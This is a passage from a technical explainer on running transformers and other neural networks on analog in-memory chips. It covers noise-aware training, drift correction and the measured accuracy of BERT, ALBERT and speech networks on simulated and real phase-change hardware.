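Amplification depends on depth because every layer adds noise. In Tarawneh's theory, these contributions add up in G², which grows in proportion to the number of layers. A plain network with four times as many layers therefore has twice the G and tolerates half as much noise. Transformers have residual connections, which add each block's output to a running signal. Scaling each block's output by one over the square root of the number of layers keeps the tolerable noise from falling with depth.

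*Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) gives the simplest account of error in a residual network, which adds up the errors of the layers. Over 24 layers, independent errors of equal size add up to about 4.9 times the error of one layer, while errors that always point in the same direction add up to 24 times. This sum leaves out how an error in one layer changes what later layers compute. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) includes that effect in a bound that multiplies each layer's error by a factor for every layer after it. If each factor is 1.1, an error in the first of 24 layers can grow about ninefold.

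That bound assumes the worst case at every step, and real transformers seem to do better. *Echo* (2026), a study of rounding errors in communication between processors, cites evidence that small perturbations grow only as fast as the signal itself, which would keep the relative error roughly constant. Its own guarantee still depends on the assumption that the network doesn't keep amplifying errors from layer to layer.

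It is also unclear whether errors in early or late layers do more damage. Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026), in *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, found that noise in early layers did more damage, but they tested small networks that recognised handwritten digits, with only 20 neurons per hidden layer. In large language models, *Not All Errors Are Equal* reports that early blocks partly correct injected faults, but those faults were single flipped bits, not noise on every weight.

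### Small models and reused weights

Weight errors cancel less fully in small models. *HPD* (2025) added weight noise to Mamba models, which process text with a running internal state instead of attention, and the smallest, with 130 million weights, degraded most. This agrees with the results of Chen and colleagues and of Gan and Isola. Size may not be the only cause, since larger models are also usually better trained.

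Reusing weights across layers removes another source of cancellation. ALBERT applies one set of weights in all 12 of its layers, so its tiles compute 1,285 products per input on average, about ten times as many as BERT's. In BERT, each layer has its own error map, and 12 independent errors of equal size typically add up to about 3.5 times one of them. In ALBERT, the same errors recur in every layer, and they add up to 12 times one of them if their effects line up. This may partly explain why the simulated tile did so much more harm to ALBERT than to BERT on the sentence-pair test, where ALBERT's error was only 15.1% with exact weights. Another possible reason is that ALBERT has only 7.8 million weights on the tiles, less than a tenth of BERT's.

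## How does noise-aware training work?

When a network loses too much accuracy on an analog chip, as ALBERT did, engineers can retrain it in software with simulated chip errors in its computations. This is called noise-aware or hardware-aware training. Because it happens before anyone programs the chip, it doesn't increase the time or energy the chip needs for each answer.

### The training loop

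In ordinary training, the network processes a small batch of examples (the forward pass) and a loss function measures how wrong its outputs are. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change with each weight, and every weight moves slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Noise-aware training changes the forward pass and adds some steps after the update:

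```
W = weights of an already trained network
for each batch of training examples:
    Z = fresh Gaussian random numbers, one per weight
    W_noisy = W + gamma * max|W| * Z
    run the forward pass with W_noisy, rounding and clipping
        each tile's inputs and outputs as the converters would
    compute the loss and its gradient
    update W, not W_noisy
    clip outlying values in W
    adjust the input ranges and output scales
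program W onto the chip
```

The noise is peak-scaled, so its typical size is the noise level, gamma, times the largest weight. With gamma at 0.03 and a largest weight of 0.6, the typical error is 0.018. A weight of 0.300 might act as 0.322 in one batch and 0.287 in the next. Training applies each update to the noise-free weight, so if the gradient from the first batch gives an update of −0.005, the weight becomes 0.295, not 0.317. If the noise stayed in the weights, the errors would accumulate. Over 10,000 batches, random steps of 0.018 typically add up to 1.8, three times the largest weight.

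Joshi et al. and Büchel et al. use the clean weights in the backward pass, while Rasch et al. use the same noisy weights in both passes, which is the mathematically consistent choice. The difference may not matter much, since Joshi et al. saw no further gain when they added noise to the backward pass. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would block the gradient, so researchers usually use the straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding in the backward pass.

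Rasch and colleagues draw new noise once per batch and note that this becomes less effective as batches get larger. IBM's simulator can also draw separate noise for every example, and Le Gallo and colleagues found that this made relatively small networks more robust. They suggest starting with a learning rate, which sets the size of each update, about ten times lower than in the original training.

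Clipping keeps outliers from raising the noise on all the other weights. Joshi and colleagues clip each layer at 2 or 2.5 standard deviations after every update. In a layer of 10,000 Gaussian weights, the largest is usually about 4 standard deviations from zero, so clipping at 2 roughly halves the noise.

The input range sets which input value gets the longest voltage pulse, and training can find a compromise between clipping large inputs and rounding all inputs coarsely. In IBM's simulator, the gradient widens the range when clipping increases the loss, and a separate term narrows it as long as only a small share of inputs, such as 5%, is clipped. The output scales convert the ADC's readings back into the numbers that the next layer expects, and Rasch and colleagues learn one scale for each column.

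### Why retraining helps

The training loss, averaged over many random draws of the noise, is the expected loss of the noisy network. For small errors, this equals the clean loss plus the curvature term from the previous section, so training lowers both and favours flat solutions.

Noise-aware training also tends to make the weights more compact, because large weights and outputs increase the errors that the training corrects. Rasch and colleagues found that the weight distributions of their 11 networks had much shorter tails after noise-aware training, but part of this change came from giving each column its own scale, which shortens the tails by itself.

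Ingredients other than random noise also help. Rasch and colleagues retrained ResNet-32, the image classifier that Joshi and colleagues had stored on a real chip, with and without random noise. The table gives the error rates on Rasch's simulated tile, compared with 5.8% on exact hardware.

| Retraining of ResNet-32 | After 1 hour | After 1 day | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9% | 14.3% | 22.6% |
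| Converters and other hardware limits, no random noise | 8.0% | 8.7% | 11.4% |
| The same with random noise added | 7.1% | 7.5% | 8.4% |

Retraining without random noise achieved about four fifths of the improvement. Adding random noise (programming errors, read noise and electronic noise at the outputs) cut the error by a further 1 point after an hour and 3 points after a year, so it helps more as the chip ages. Retraining with electronic noise alone reduced the error to 7.4% after an hour, but only to 10.3% after a year. Joshi and colleagues also found that noisy retraining left the weights close to their original values and mainly changed the settings of batch normalisation, a step that rescales and shifts each layer's outputs. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from adjusting the scale of the network's signals.

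The exact form of the noise matters less. Joshi and colleagues also tried adding noise to the layers' inputs, to their outputs or only to the images, and adding weight noise proportional to each weight. With tuning, all four methods gave similar accuracy just after programming. Noise scaled to the largest weight didn't need this tuning, and weight noise preserved accuracy better over time.

### Random errors and fixed errors

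Engineers could instead measure the error map of one chip and train the network with exactly those errors, so that it could compensate for them. Rasch and colleagues concede that this can greatly increase accuracy. But the compensation would be wrong for any other chip, so someone would have to repeat the training for every chip, and again whenever a chip is rewritten.

Fresh random noise prevents this kind of compensation, because an adjustment that cancels one draw won't cancel the next. Training keeps only the changes that help across many draws. Rasch and colleagues therefore train each network once for a whole family of chips, without using any chip's map of stuck devices.

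Quantisation-aware training prepares networks for digital chips with low-precision weights by rounding the weights in every forward pass. Rounding is deterministic, so if the allowed values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.33 always becomes 0.3, and other weights can make up for the missing 0.03. On analog hardware, the same weight might become 0.31 on one chip and 0.36 on another. Büchel and colleagues argue that quantisation-aware training overfits to the rounding error and so doesn't prepare a network for other kinds of error. This explains why a network trained for 4 bits can still do badly on an analog chip whose errors are about as large as 4-bit rounding errors.

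### The experiment on phase-change memory

Joshi and colleagues compared the two approaches. They first trained ResNet-32 normally to 93.87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then retrained it with noise for up to 150 passes through the training images. The devices' median programming error over the eleven target conductances was 0.94 µS, which is 3.8% of the 25 µS maximum, so the team set the noise level, gamma, to 0.038.

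To choose the learning rate, they measured the trained network's accuracy with noise and found the point in its original training when it had been equally accurate. They then followed the original learning-rate schedule from that point. Accuracy fell by at least 1 point when they left out any one of this schedule, the clipping or the pretrained starting weights.

The first test was a simulation that applied the measured programming errors to the weights. The noise-trained network scored 93.7%, less than 0.2 points below clean accuracy. A network trained with 4-bit weights lost more than 1 point, but still did better than one with ordinary training. On ImageNet, a much harder test with 1,000 classes, ResNet-34 (21.8 million weights) scored 71.6% with noise-aware training, about 6 points more than with ordinary or 4-bit training.

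They then programmed ResNet-32 onto 723,444 real devices, two per weight, without first excluding faulty ones. Of the devices with a nonzero target, 99.1% reached it. Accuracy 25 seconds after programming was 93.75%, almost the same as in the simulation.

The equipment read each device separately at intervals over a day, and software used the readings to compute the matrix products. The result therefore includes real programming errors, read noise, drift and stuck devices, but not voltage losses in the wires or errors from adding currents in a column. In a separate simulation, 8-bit converters reduced accuracy by less than 0.05 points on CIFAR-10 and less than 0.15 on ImageNet.

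### Correcting for drift

Noise-aware training did not prevent the collapse that uncorrected drift caused in this network. Joshi and colleagues therefore gave each layer its own correction factor:

corrected output = output × S_0 / S_t

S_0 is the total current from the layer's columns at a fixed test voltage shortly after programming, and S_t is the same measurement later. If the current has fallen to 74% of S_0, the correction factor S_0/S_t is 1.35. The chip can take the measurement while idle, and the factor can be merged with batch normalisation, so the correction adds no computation per image. With it, accuracy stayed above 92.6% for a day.

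In simulations by Joshi and colleagues, the remaining gradual decline came from devices drifting at different rates, and the short-term fluctuations came from read noise. To reduce both, they also recalibrated batch normalisation, which standardises each output using its mean and variance recorded during training. These statistics become outdated as the devices change, so they recorded them again by passing 2,600 training images through the network. This in effect gave each column its own scale and offset.

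Accuracy, computed from the conductances measured on the chip, then stayed above 93.5% for a day. In simulation, recalibration improved accuracy after a year by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 points on ImageNet, compared with the single factor. When the first and last layers also ran on digital hardware, ResNet-34 stayed above 71% for the simulated year.

The drawback is that the system must store the calibration images and periodically reprocess them. The single factor works for any network, but this image-based method doesn't transfer directly to transformers, which usually normalise each token's vector using values computed from that vector and so have no stored statistics to update.

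### Choosing the noise level

A natural choice for gamma is the noise level expected on the chip. Joshi and colleagues found that networks usually did best when training noise was about as strong as test noise, though a broad range of training levels gave similar results. With matching training and test noise, ResNet-32 stayed within 0.5 points of its clean accuracy at noise levels up to 5%. Clean accuracy held up to a training noise level of about 8%, above which the network could not reach it in the same training time. Networks tolerated less noise on ImageNet, where noise in every layer lowered accuracy by more than 0.5 points at a level of about 1.2%.

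Several groups train with more noise than programming alone would cause. Rasch and colleagues used two to five times the measured programming error for most of the networks whose settings they report. They chose the noise levels that gave the best average accuracy from one second to one year after programming, so the extra noise probably makes up for drift, which their training leaves out.

*Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) reports a similar margin for Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, adapted by training small added matrices. The training noise was 6.7%. With simulated phase-change noise before any drift, the model scored 76.2% on HellaSwag, between its scores at noise levels of 3% and 4%, so the training noise was about twice as strong as the simulated chip's. At the full 6.7%, it scored only 67.7%, compared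 with 78.9% without noise, so training at a given noise level doesn't guarantee good accuracy at that level.

Too much training noise also lowers accuracy on exact weights. In *ABNAT*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on photographs in 100 classes, using a small vision transformer, which processes patches of an image as tokens. They simulated chips that store each weight as eight separate bits and gave each bit an error proportional to its value, so their noise levels are not comparable with gamma. They ran each network in the table at the noise level it was trained with, and each figure is an average over 30 random draws.

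| Noise level | Ordinary training | Noise-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 86.3% | 85.0% |
| 0.10 | 64.3% | 79.2% |
| 0.15 | 10.1% | 71.5% |
| 0.20 | 2.1% | 58.9% |

At the lowest noise level, noise-aware training did slightly worse than ordinary training. At the highest, it turned a useless network into a moderately accurate one, but that network scored only 69.6% when Yao and colleagues ran it with exact weights. The original network scored 86.3% even with some noise, so noise-aware training lowered accuracy with exact weights by at least 16 points. A network trained for a very noisy chip is therefore a poor choice for a less noisy one.

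### Learning from the clean model

Distillation can recover some of this loss. In distillation, a student network learns to match a teacher network's full list of probabilities, perhaps 80% cat, 17% dog and 3% fox, rather than just the correct label, "cat". Here the teacher is the clean model and the student is the same model with noisy weights. *Noisy Machines* (2020) proposed combining distillation with noisy training on the grounds that noise reduces how much a network can represent.

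In tests by Yao and colleagues, distillation raised the network's accuracy from 58.9% to 62.5% at noise level 0.20, and from 69.6% to 72.5% with exact weights. Also training the student to match the teacher's attention patterns raised accuracy further, to 70.1% with noise and 79.3% without. This took about 83% more training time than plain noise-aware training. Matching only the last four layers took about 41% more and gave almost the same accuracy.

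Rasch and colleagues found that distillation helped when training was short, but for most of their networks the benefit disappeared with longer training. The main exception was a speech recognition network with 32,000 possible outputs, where the teacher's probabilities carry far more information than a single label. This suggests that distillation should help language models, which also choose among many thousands of tokens. In the vision transformer tests, training on the teacher's probabilities alone worked as well as combining them with the correct labels, averaged over the four noise levels.

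## How well do BERT and other networks from before large language models tolerate device noise?

BERT loses little accuracy on simulated phase-change tiles if it is first retrained with noise. Two IBM studies tested it on the same eight language tasks. Its average score fell by 1.3 points after a simulated month in one study and by 0.5 points after a simulated year in the other. Without retraining, the losses are larger and depend heavily on how the researchers prepared the weights.

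### BERT on eight language tasks

Both studies used GLUE, a collection of short-text tests. These include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, judging whether a film review is positive, and the sentence-pair test from earlier sections. The largest, MNLI, involves determining whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

Spoon and colleagues started from a pretrained BERT with 110 million weights and fine-tuned a separate copy for each task, adding noise in the forward pass. They simulated tiles with 8-bit DACs, 10-bit ADCs and one pair of devices per weight, and corrected for average drift. For each task they trained five copies, kept the best and tested it 25 times at each of five points from one second to one month after programming.

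After a month, the average score was 1.29 points below that of BERT on exact hardware. Several tasks showed no loss, while MNLI lost about 4 points. Spoon and colleagues reported scores on the validation data and chose the best of five copies, which slightly inflates the results. The inflation is greatest on small data sets, where scores vary most from copy to copy. MNLI has the most training data of the eight tasks, so its result is probably the least inflated.

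They also simulated a better device, with half the programming and read noise but the same drift. The average loss fell by about half, to 0.6 points. The quadratic rule for small errors predicts a fall to about a quarter, and the unchanged drift probably accounts for part of the difference.

The attention products, which digital circuits compute, did not need high precision either. Spoon and colleagues reduced them to 6-bit integers and saw no significant loss on the four largest tasks a month after programming. They estimate that each of these digital multiplications uses about one-eleventh as much energy as in the usual 16-bit format.

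Eight tasks need eight sets of weights, which require either eight sets of tiles or frequent reprogramming. Li (2026) proposes keeping one set of analog weights fixed and storing the differences between tasks in small digital matrices, which adds about 4% to the time or work of each layer.

### BERT without retraining

The small rise in BERT's error given earlier, from 14.6% to 16.0% on the sentence-pair test an hour after programming, comes from the February 2023 preprint by Rasch and colleagues, who first clipped outlying weights. Their published paper from August 2023 doesn't mention this step, and in it BERT's error rises to 22.9% after an hour and 28.0% after a year. A network that always answers "yes" has an error of 32%. After an hour, BERT had lost 8% of its advantage over such a network in the preprint and nearly half in the published paper.

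This is probably because unclipped outliers raise the noise on the other weights in their columns. But clipping also changes the network, and for some networks it did far more harm than good. A speech recognition network with 57 million weights had an error of 28.2% in the preprint and 12.3% in the published paper, compared with 11.8% on exact hardware. The two versions may differ in other settings too, so clipping may not explain the whole gap.

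In both versions, "without retraining" means that Rasch and colleagues froze the analog weights but ran 1,000 batches of training data through the simulated tiles to adjust the input ranges and other digital settings. A network copied onto a chip without this adjustment could do worse.

ALBERT failed in both the preprint and the published paper, with errors of 31.5% and 32.0% on the sentence-pair test. All 24 simulated chips in the published test had exactly the same error, as would happen if the network gave the same answer to every question.

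### Eleven networks after retraining

Rasch and colleagues then retrained all eleven of their networks with noise. Six were convolutional networks, which classify images by sliding small filters across them. Three were built from LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state forward, and the other two were BERT and ALBERT. The table gives error rates from the published paper for nine of the networks, leaving out two smaller image classifiers.

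| Network and task | Exact hardware | Not retrained, 1 hour | Retrained, 1 hour | Retrained, 1 year | Iso-accurate after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-16, photographs in 100 classes | 20.00% | 25.11% | 19.78% | 21.12% | yes |
| ResNet-50, photographs in 1,000 classes | 23.87% | 36.51% | 24.83% | 27.21% | no |
| DenseNet-121, same photographs | 25.57% | 35.59% | 26.96% | 30.85% | no |
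| WideResNet-50, same photographs | 21.53% | 34.14% | 23.76% | 26.71% | no |
| BERT, eight GLUE tasks | 17.47% | not tested | 17.55% | 17.99% | yes |
| ALBERT, eight GLUE tasks | 19.46% | not tested | 20.45% | 22.18% | no |
| LSTM, scoring speech sounds | 14.05% | 15.43% | 14.24% | 14.42% | yes |
| LSTM, predicting the next word | 72.90% | 73.11% | 73.00% | 73.10% | yes |
| RNN-T, transcribing speech | 11.80% | 12.33% | 12.36% | 12.78% | yes |

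Five of the eleven networks reached iso-accuracy after retraining. Retraining cut the average loss of normalised accuracy across all eleven from 11.3% to 1.1%. The comparison is not exact for the two transformers, because Rasch and colleagues tested them on one task before retraining and on eight afterwards.

BERT's error increase of 0.08 points after an hour is smaller than its standard error of 0.12, so it can't be distinguished from no loss. This is a better result than Spoon and colleagues obtained, even though Rasch and colleagues averaged over repeated training runs instead of picking the best one. After a year, BERT was at 98.9%, just below the iso-accuracy threshold.

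Two of the speech networks, when not retrained, became more accurate over time. The LSTM that scores speech sounds had an error of 21.4% one second after programming, 15.4% after an hour and 14.8% after a day. Its outputs were at first too large for the ADC, which clipped them, but they shrank to fit the ADC's range as the conductances drifted down. Much of the early error in these networks therefore came from a mismatch between the scale of their outputs and the ADC's range, which is easier to fix than random errors in the weights.

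### Why convolutional networks did worse than recurrent ones

The convolutional networks lost the most accuracy, even though Rasch and colleagues ran the first and last layers of the four largest on exact digital hardware. They don't settle on a reason, and several explanations fit part of the evidence.

Differences in how often networks reuse their tiles may help explain the ranking. A convolutional network applies the same filter at many positions in an image, so each tile computes between 286 and 537 products per image. The figures are 17 and 26 for the first two LSTM networks in the table. But the RNN-T reuses its tiles up to 790 times per recording and was still iso-accurate, so reuse alone can't explain the ranking.

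Filters are also small, so each sum has fewer errors that can cancel out. DenseNet-121 fills only 9.8% of the devices on its tiles, and it seemed the most affected by weight errors of all eleven networks. But WideResNet-50, which fills 86%, did worse than DenseNet-121 after an hour.

Depth probably matters too. DenseNet-121, with 121 layers, lost 7.1% of its advantage over guessing within a year, more than any other network. The LSTM networks have between two and about seven main layers. They also pass many values through functions that flatten out at both ends, so an error in an already large value hardly changes the result. The ReLU units in convolutional networks pass such an error on in full. The explanation based on these functions is plausible, but the study did not test it.

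Differences in training complicate the comparison. According to the preprint, the next-word LSTM, the most robust network, trained with five times the measured programming error and with 1% of its devices stuck at zero. The large convolutional networks mostly trained with about three times the programming error, and limited computing time kept most of them to fewer than 12 passes through the data. However, the RNN-T trained for only one to five passes, with noise no stronger than the measured error, and still did well. Training WideResNet-50 for 75 passes made little difference. Network type therefore seems to matter even after allowing for differences in training.

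Most of the accuracy loss in convolutional networks came from a few layers. Rasch and colleagues ranked the layers by sensitivity and removed the phase-change noise from the most sensitive ones. ResNet-50 reached iso-accuracy once 2% of its weights were free of this noise, ResNet-18 needed 6.4%, and DenseNet-121 needed 11.3%. A chip designer could protect so few weights by using more devices for each one. WideResNet-50 would still fall short of iso-accuracy, because noise and rounding outside the memory devices lowered its accuracy by about 2% on their own.

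### Which errors do the most harm

Rasch and colleagues raised the tile's matrix-vector multiplication error from 15% to 20% using one source of error at a time. Each source added an error of about 13%, since the squares of independent errors add. Coarser converters, noise added at the outputs and an S-shaped response in the analog-to-digital converter did by far the most damage. Programming errors, read noise, stuck devices and voltage losses in the wires did much less. Convolutional networks were the most sensitive to almost everything and LSTM networks the least.

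The MVM error calculation uses random inputs that fill much of the tile's range, but the inputs to a real layer are often much smaller. If the inputs are a tenth as large, a weight error that was 13% of the output stays at 13%, while noise added at the output grows from 13% to 130%.

The ranking compares errors of equal size, but the errors on a real tile differ in size. Rounding evenly spread inputs to 6 bits adds an MVM error of only about 1.6%, while rounding to 3 bits adds about 13%. Consistent with this, Rasch and colleagues found that designers could cut the DAC from 8 bits to 6 with little effect on any of the eleven networks. The networks have much less margin for weight errors. ResNet-18 lost another 1% of its accuracy when the total phase-change noise rose to 1.2 times the measured level, while the next-word LSTM tolerated 3.3 times. For a convolutional network on existing phase-change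 devices, weight noise is therefore the tighter limit, even though output noise does more harm at equal strength.

Stuck devices are a problem mainly when they conduct. The least robust network tolerated 0.42% of devices stuck at zero, and some of the recurrent networks tolerated 3 to 4%. But as few as 0.05% stuck at maximum or random conductances caused a noticeable loss of accuracy in some large convolutional networks. Avoiding that loss would require a larger share of working devices than the 99% that Le Gallo and colleagues measured on most of their tiles. The simulations used one pair of devices per weight, and designs with two pairs can partly compensate for a bad device.

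### Why ALBERT is more fragile than BERT

Comparing ALBERT with BERT nearly isolates the effect of reusing weights. ALBERT has the same structure as BERT and performs the same number of tile operations per input, about 61,000, but it shares one set of weights across its layers. After retraining, its error on the GLUE tasks was 1.0 point above its clean error after an hour and 2.7 points above after a year, compared with 0.1 and 0.5 points for BERT.

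If the recurring errors in ALBERT's layers all push the output in the same direction, the expected rise in loss can be up to twelve times as large as in BERT, so ALBERT would tolerate about 3.5 times less noise. If the effects of different layers were unrelated, ALBERT would not have this disadvantage. The simulations don't show how closely related these effects are.

Retraining is also harder with shared weights, since an adjustment that helps one layer alters the other eleven. Spoon and colleagues expected smaller transformers in general to be challenging for analog chips, because having fewer unique weights can make a model less robust. Results on ALBERT can't distinguish the two explanations, because it has fewer unique weights and also shares them across layers. Programming twelve separate copies of its weights, one for each layer, would distinguish them, because each layer would then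 have its own errors while the network stayed the same. This would take about as many devices as BERT, which removes ALBERT's main advantage on a chip.

ALBERT is small enough to fit on one existing chip and was the first transformer of a meaningful size to run on analog hardware. In *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* (2025), IBM researchers programmed its 7.1 million shared weights into 28.3 million phase-change devices, four per weight. The chip multiplied by these weights for all twelve layers. On seven GLUE tasks, the average accuracy was 1.8% below that of the same model in software, and several tasks showed no meaningful loss.

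Noise-aware fine-tuning improved accuracy by 4.4% on average, so without it the loss would have been about 6%. That loss seems small compared with the simulated collapse on the sentence-pair test, but this may be because it is an average over seven tasks. A 17-point fall on one task would lower the average by only 2.4 points. Using four devices per weight, rather than the simulation's two, probably also helped.

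Drift reduced accuracy by about 5% over 30 days, and recalibrating the outputs cut this loss to less than 1%. The chip did slightly worse than the simulation, even though the simulation used fewer devices per weight. The simulated loss was 1.0 point after an hour and 1.6 points after a day. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ a little, but a somewhat larger loss is expected on the real chip, which has errors that the simulation leaves out.

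### Speech recognition on real chips

Ambrogio and colleagues ran two speech networks on their 34-tile phase-change chip. The smaller one, which sorts spoken keywords into 12 classes, used four tiles and ran entirely on the chip, including the ReLU functions between layers. The researchers had retrained it with noise. They also stored each weight twice, once with its sign reversed, and ran each input through both copies to cancel fixed asymmetries in the circuits. The chip scored 86.14%, a small loss from 86.75% in software, but the task is easy and a convolutional network gets about 90% on it.

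The larger network is an RNN-T that transcribes English speech, with more than 45 million weights on over 140 million devices across five chips. The tiles held 99.9% of the weights. The small final layer that picks each letter was too sensitive to noise, so it ran on an ordinary computer, along with the activation functions and the element-by-element products inside each LSTM. The tiles did about 325 operations for every one done off the chips.

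Ambrogio and colleagues put the published weights on the chips without retraining. On 2,513 recordings, the word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken) rose from 7.45% in software to 9.48% on the chips. After more than a week of drift without recalibration, it was 9.89%.

Ambrogio and colleagues report that their best result reached 98.1% of the software's accuracy, which is correct but makes the loss look small. In the main test, the chips made about 27% more word errors than the software. The researchers counted a result as equivalent to the software if it reached at least 99% of the software's accuracy, which meant a word error rate of 8.38% or lower.

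Each layer stayed within that limit when it ran on a chip and the others ran in software. With all the layers on chips, the total accuracy loss was larger than the sum of the separate losses. The audio encoder's first layer caused the most loss, probably because its errors pass to every later layer. In a software test, rounding that layer's weights to about 3.5 bits raised the word error rate to 42%.

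They reduced the damage by spreading the layer's input over more rows. They multiplied the input by a fixed random matrix M in digital circuits and stored the weights multiplied by the pseudoinverse of M, which undoes the multiplication. The correct output stays the same, but each output now sums over more devices, so more of their independent errors cancel. This lowered the chips' word error rate to 9.26% but required more digital computation.

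The RNN-T that Rasch and colleagues simulated without retraining lost about 0.5 points after an hour, while the similar network on the real chips lost 2.0. Part of the gap may have nothing to do with the simulation, because the two networks have different layers and transcribe different recordings, and Rasch and colleagues had also tuned the input ranges on training data. But these are the only two results here for a large network of the same type, and they suggest some caution about the simulated figures for BERT.

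### What the tasks require

The GLUE tasks require a network to process a text once and give a simple output, usually one of two or three labels, or in one task a score for how similar two sentences are. Both IBM studies limited inputs to 128 tokens. Each task also came with its own training examples, so the retrained BERT had to do only the task it had been retrained on with noise.

The image classifiers likewise choose one label per image. The speech tasks produce longer outputs, but the noisy network mostly doesn't have to keep track of them. The next-word LSTM predicts each word of a fixed text and then receives the correct word, even if its prediction was wrong. The LSTM that scores speech sounds only estimates which sound each short slice of audio contains, and a separate program on exact digital hardware assembles the words.

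Only the two RNN-T networks feed their output back in. After each letter, the decoder, a smaller LSTM, takes that letter as its next input, so a wrong letter can affect the following ones. The encoder processes only the recording, so mistakes in the transcript don't affect it.

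## Which parts of a transformer are most sensitive to noise?

The same noise does more harm in some of a transformer block's weight matrices than in others. If noise in a few matrices causes most of the drop in a model's score, designers can run those on exact digital circuits and keep the rest on analog tiles, as Ambrogio and colleagues did with the small final layer of their speech network. To find the sensitive matrices, researchers add noise to one part of a model, keep the other parts exact and measure how far the score falls.

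### Noise in one matrix at a time

Rahman and Qian (2026), in *Attention Under Attack*, ran this test on BERT, DistilBERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, using IBM's simulator with phase-change noise and no retraining. The tasks were judging whether a film review is positive, MNLI from GLUE, and SQuAD, in which the model marks the words in a passage that answer a question. Each run added noise to only one kind of matrix: those that compute the queries, keys and values, the one that processes the result of attention, or one of the two feed-forward matrices.

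Noise in the query, key and value matrices lowered scores the most across all tasks and models. The feed-forward matrices were the most robust, and the attention output matrix fell in between. Rahman and Qian argue that errors in queries and keys change which tokens the model attends to, and that later layers can't fully correct this. Feed-forward layers work on information that attention has already gathered.

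The ranking is less certain than it appears because the total loss was small. With noise in every matrix, BERT lost 1 point of accuracy on the film reviews and RoBERTa lost 2. That test has 872 sentences, so a point is about nine sentences, and each result is an average of only three runs. SQuAD is more informative because the losses were larger. RoBERTa's F1 score, which measures the overlap between the marked words and the correct answer, fell from 95 to 89, and DeBERTa's fell from 95 to 92. The loss also grew with input length, to more than 5 points for BERT and RoBERTa on inputs of 257 to 320 tokens.

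*Heterogeneous Mapping for Analog In-Memory Computing Accelerators* (Lammie, 2026) found a different ranking for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights in 12 blocks. Lammie put one of the model's 49 weight matrices at a time on simulated phase-change tiles, with ten noise draws for each, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 12 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

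| Noisy matrix in GPT-2 | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Attention output, first block | 33.1 |
| First feed-forward matrix, second block | 14.0 |
| Second feed-forward matrix, first block | 12.8 |
| First feed-forward matrix, third block | 11.8 |
| Attention output, last block | 7.3 |
| Final matrix that scores the next token | 6.4 |
| Queries, keys and values (one combined matrix per block) | about 1 to 3 |
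| Attention output, third to eleventh blocks | below 0.22 |

Only nine matrices raised perplexity by more than 3, so Lammie suggests running those nine digitally and the other 40 on analog tiles, but the letter doesn't include a test of that arrangement. Ambrogio and colleagues found that adding noise to several layers at once caused a larger loss than the sum of their separate losses, so the 40 matrices could do more harm together than their individual results suggest.

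### Attention or feed-forward layers

In both studies, some parts of the transformer were more sensitive to noise than others, but the studies differ on which part is most sensitive. In Lammie's study, noise in the feed-forward matrices of the early blocks did far more harm than noise in the query, key and value matrices. In Wu and colleagues' study of reasoning models, duplicating feed-forward layers also helped more than duplicating attention, though this may be partly because the feed-forward layers hold more of the weights.

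Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the noise. Rahman and Qian added electronic noise at the tile outputs as well as errors in the weights. Output noise does the most damage where the correct outputs are small, so their ranking may partly reflect which matrices produce small outputs. Lammie simulated programming errors and 8-bit converters, but first clipped each matrix at 2.5 standard deviations. Clipping alone badly damaged one of the speech networks that Rasch and colleagues tested. If the attention output matrix in GPT-2's first block depends on a few very large weights, clipping them could have caused some of the rise of 33.1, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the noise.

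The tasks differ too. A classifier needs only enough information to choose one label. On SQuAD, the model has to find the exact location of the answer in the passage, which depends heavily on attention. GPT-2 has to predict every next token in ordinary text, so it also relies on whatever its feed-forward layers contribute.

*NeuroSim V1.5* (2025) reports that attention layers in a vision transformer had 1.25 times the output error of its other layers under device variation. This supports Rahman and Qian only weakly, because a larger output error does not necessarily cause a larger loss of accuracy.

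Which parts are most sensitive also depends on the kind of error. In simulations of language models on ferroelectric capacitors, Abouagor (2026), in *FCDC*, found that errors in the analog inputs were harmful mainly in the value matrices. Chen, Stouraiti and Verma (2026), in *SMART-AIMC*, calculated sensitivity to ADC rounding and found that it varied irregularly between blocks and between the outputs of a single layer. A designer would have to measure sensitivity on the specific model, using the errors of the specific chip.

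### Early or late layers

Rahman and Qian also compared RoBERTa's attention weights on SQuAD with and without noise, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of weights match and grows as they differ more. The divergence rose with depth and peaked in the last layers. A few attention heads (the attention calculations that run in parallel within a layer) changed much more than the rest. The most common change was that attention spread over more tokens.

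Yao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their small vision transformer, where the divergence stayed low through the first eight blocks and rose sharply in the last four. But Lammie found the largest effects in the first three blocks, and Wu and colleagues gained more from duplicating early layers than late ones.

These results are compatible because they measure different things. Rahman and Qian, like Yao and colleagues, made every layer noisy, so the last layers had errors from all the earlier ones as well as their own. Attention in the last layers would therefore differ most from the clean model's even if noise did equal harm wherever it entered. Lammie made one matrix noisy at a time, which shows where noise does harm. An error in an early block passes through more layers before the output.

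Accumulated error may not fully explain why the divergence rises sharply after the eighth block. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the error, so equal and independent errors from each block would make it rise steadily. Yao and colleagues attribute the sharp rise to later blocks amplifying the errors they receive.

The average divergence had a correlation of 0.96 with the loss of accuracy across noise settings. That makes divergence a useful warning sign, but stronger noise would increase both, so the correlation doesn't show that changes in attention cause the loss.

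### Routing errors in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, many smaller networks, called experts, replace a block's single feed-forward network. A router scores each expert for the current token, and the block runs only the few with the highest scores. The others stay idle, which suits analog chips because idle tiles use little energy.

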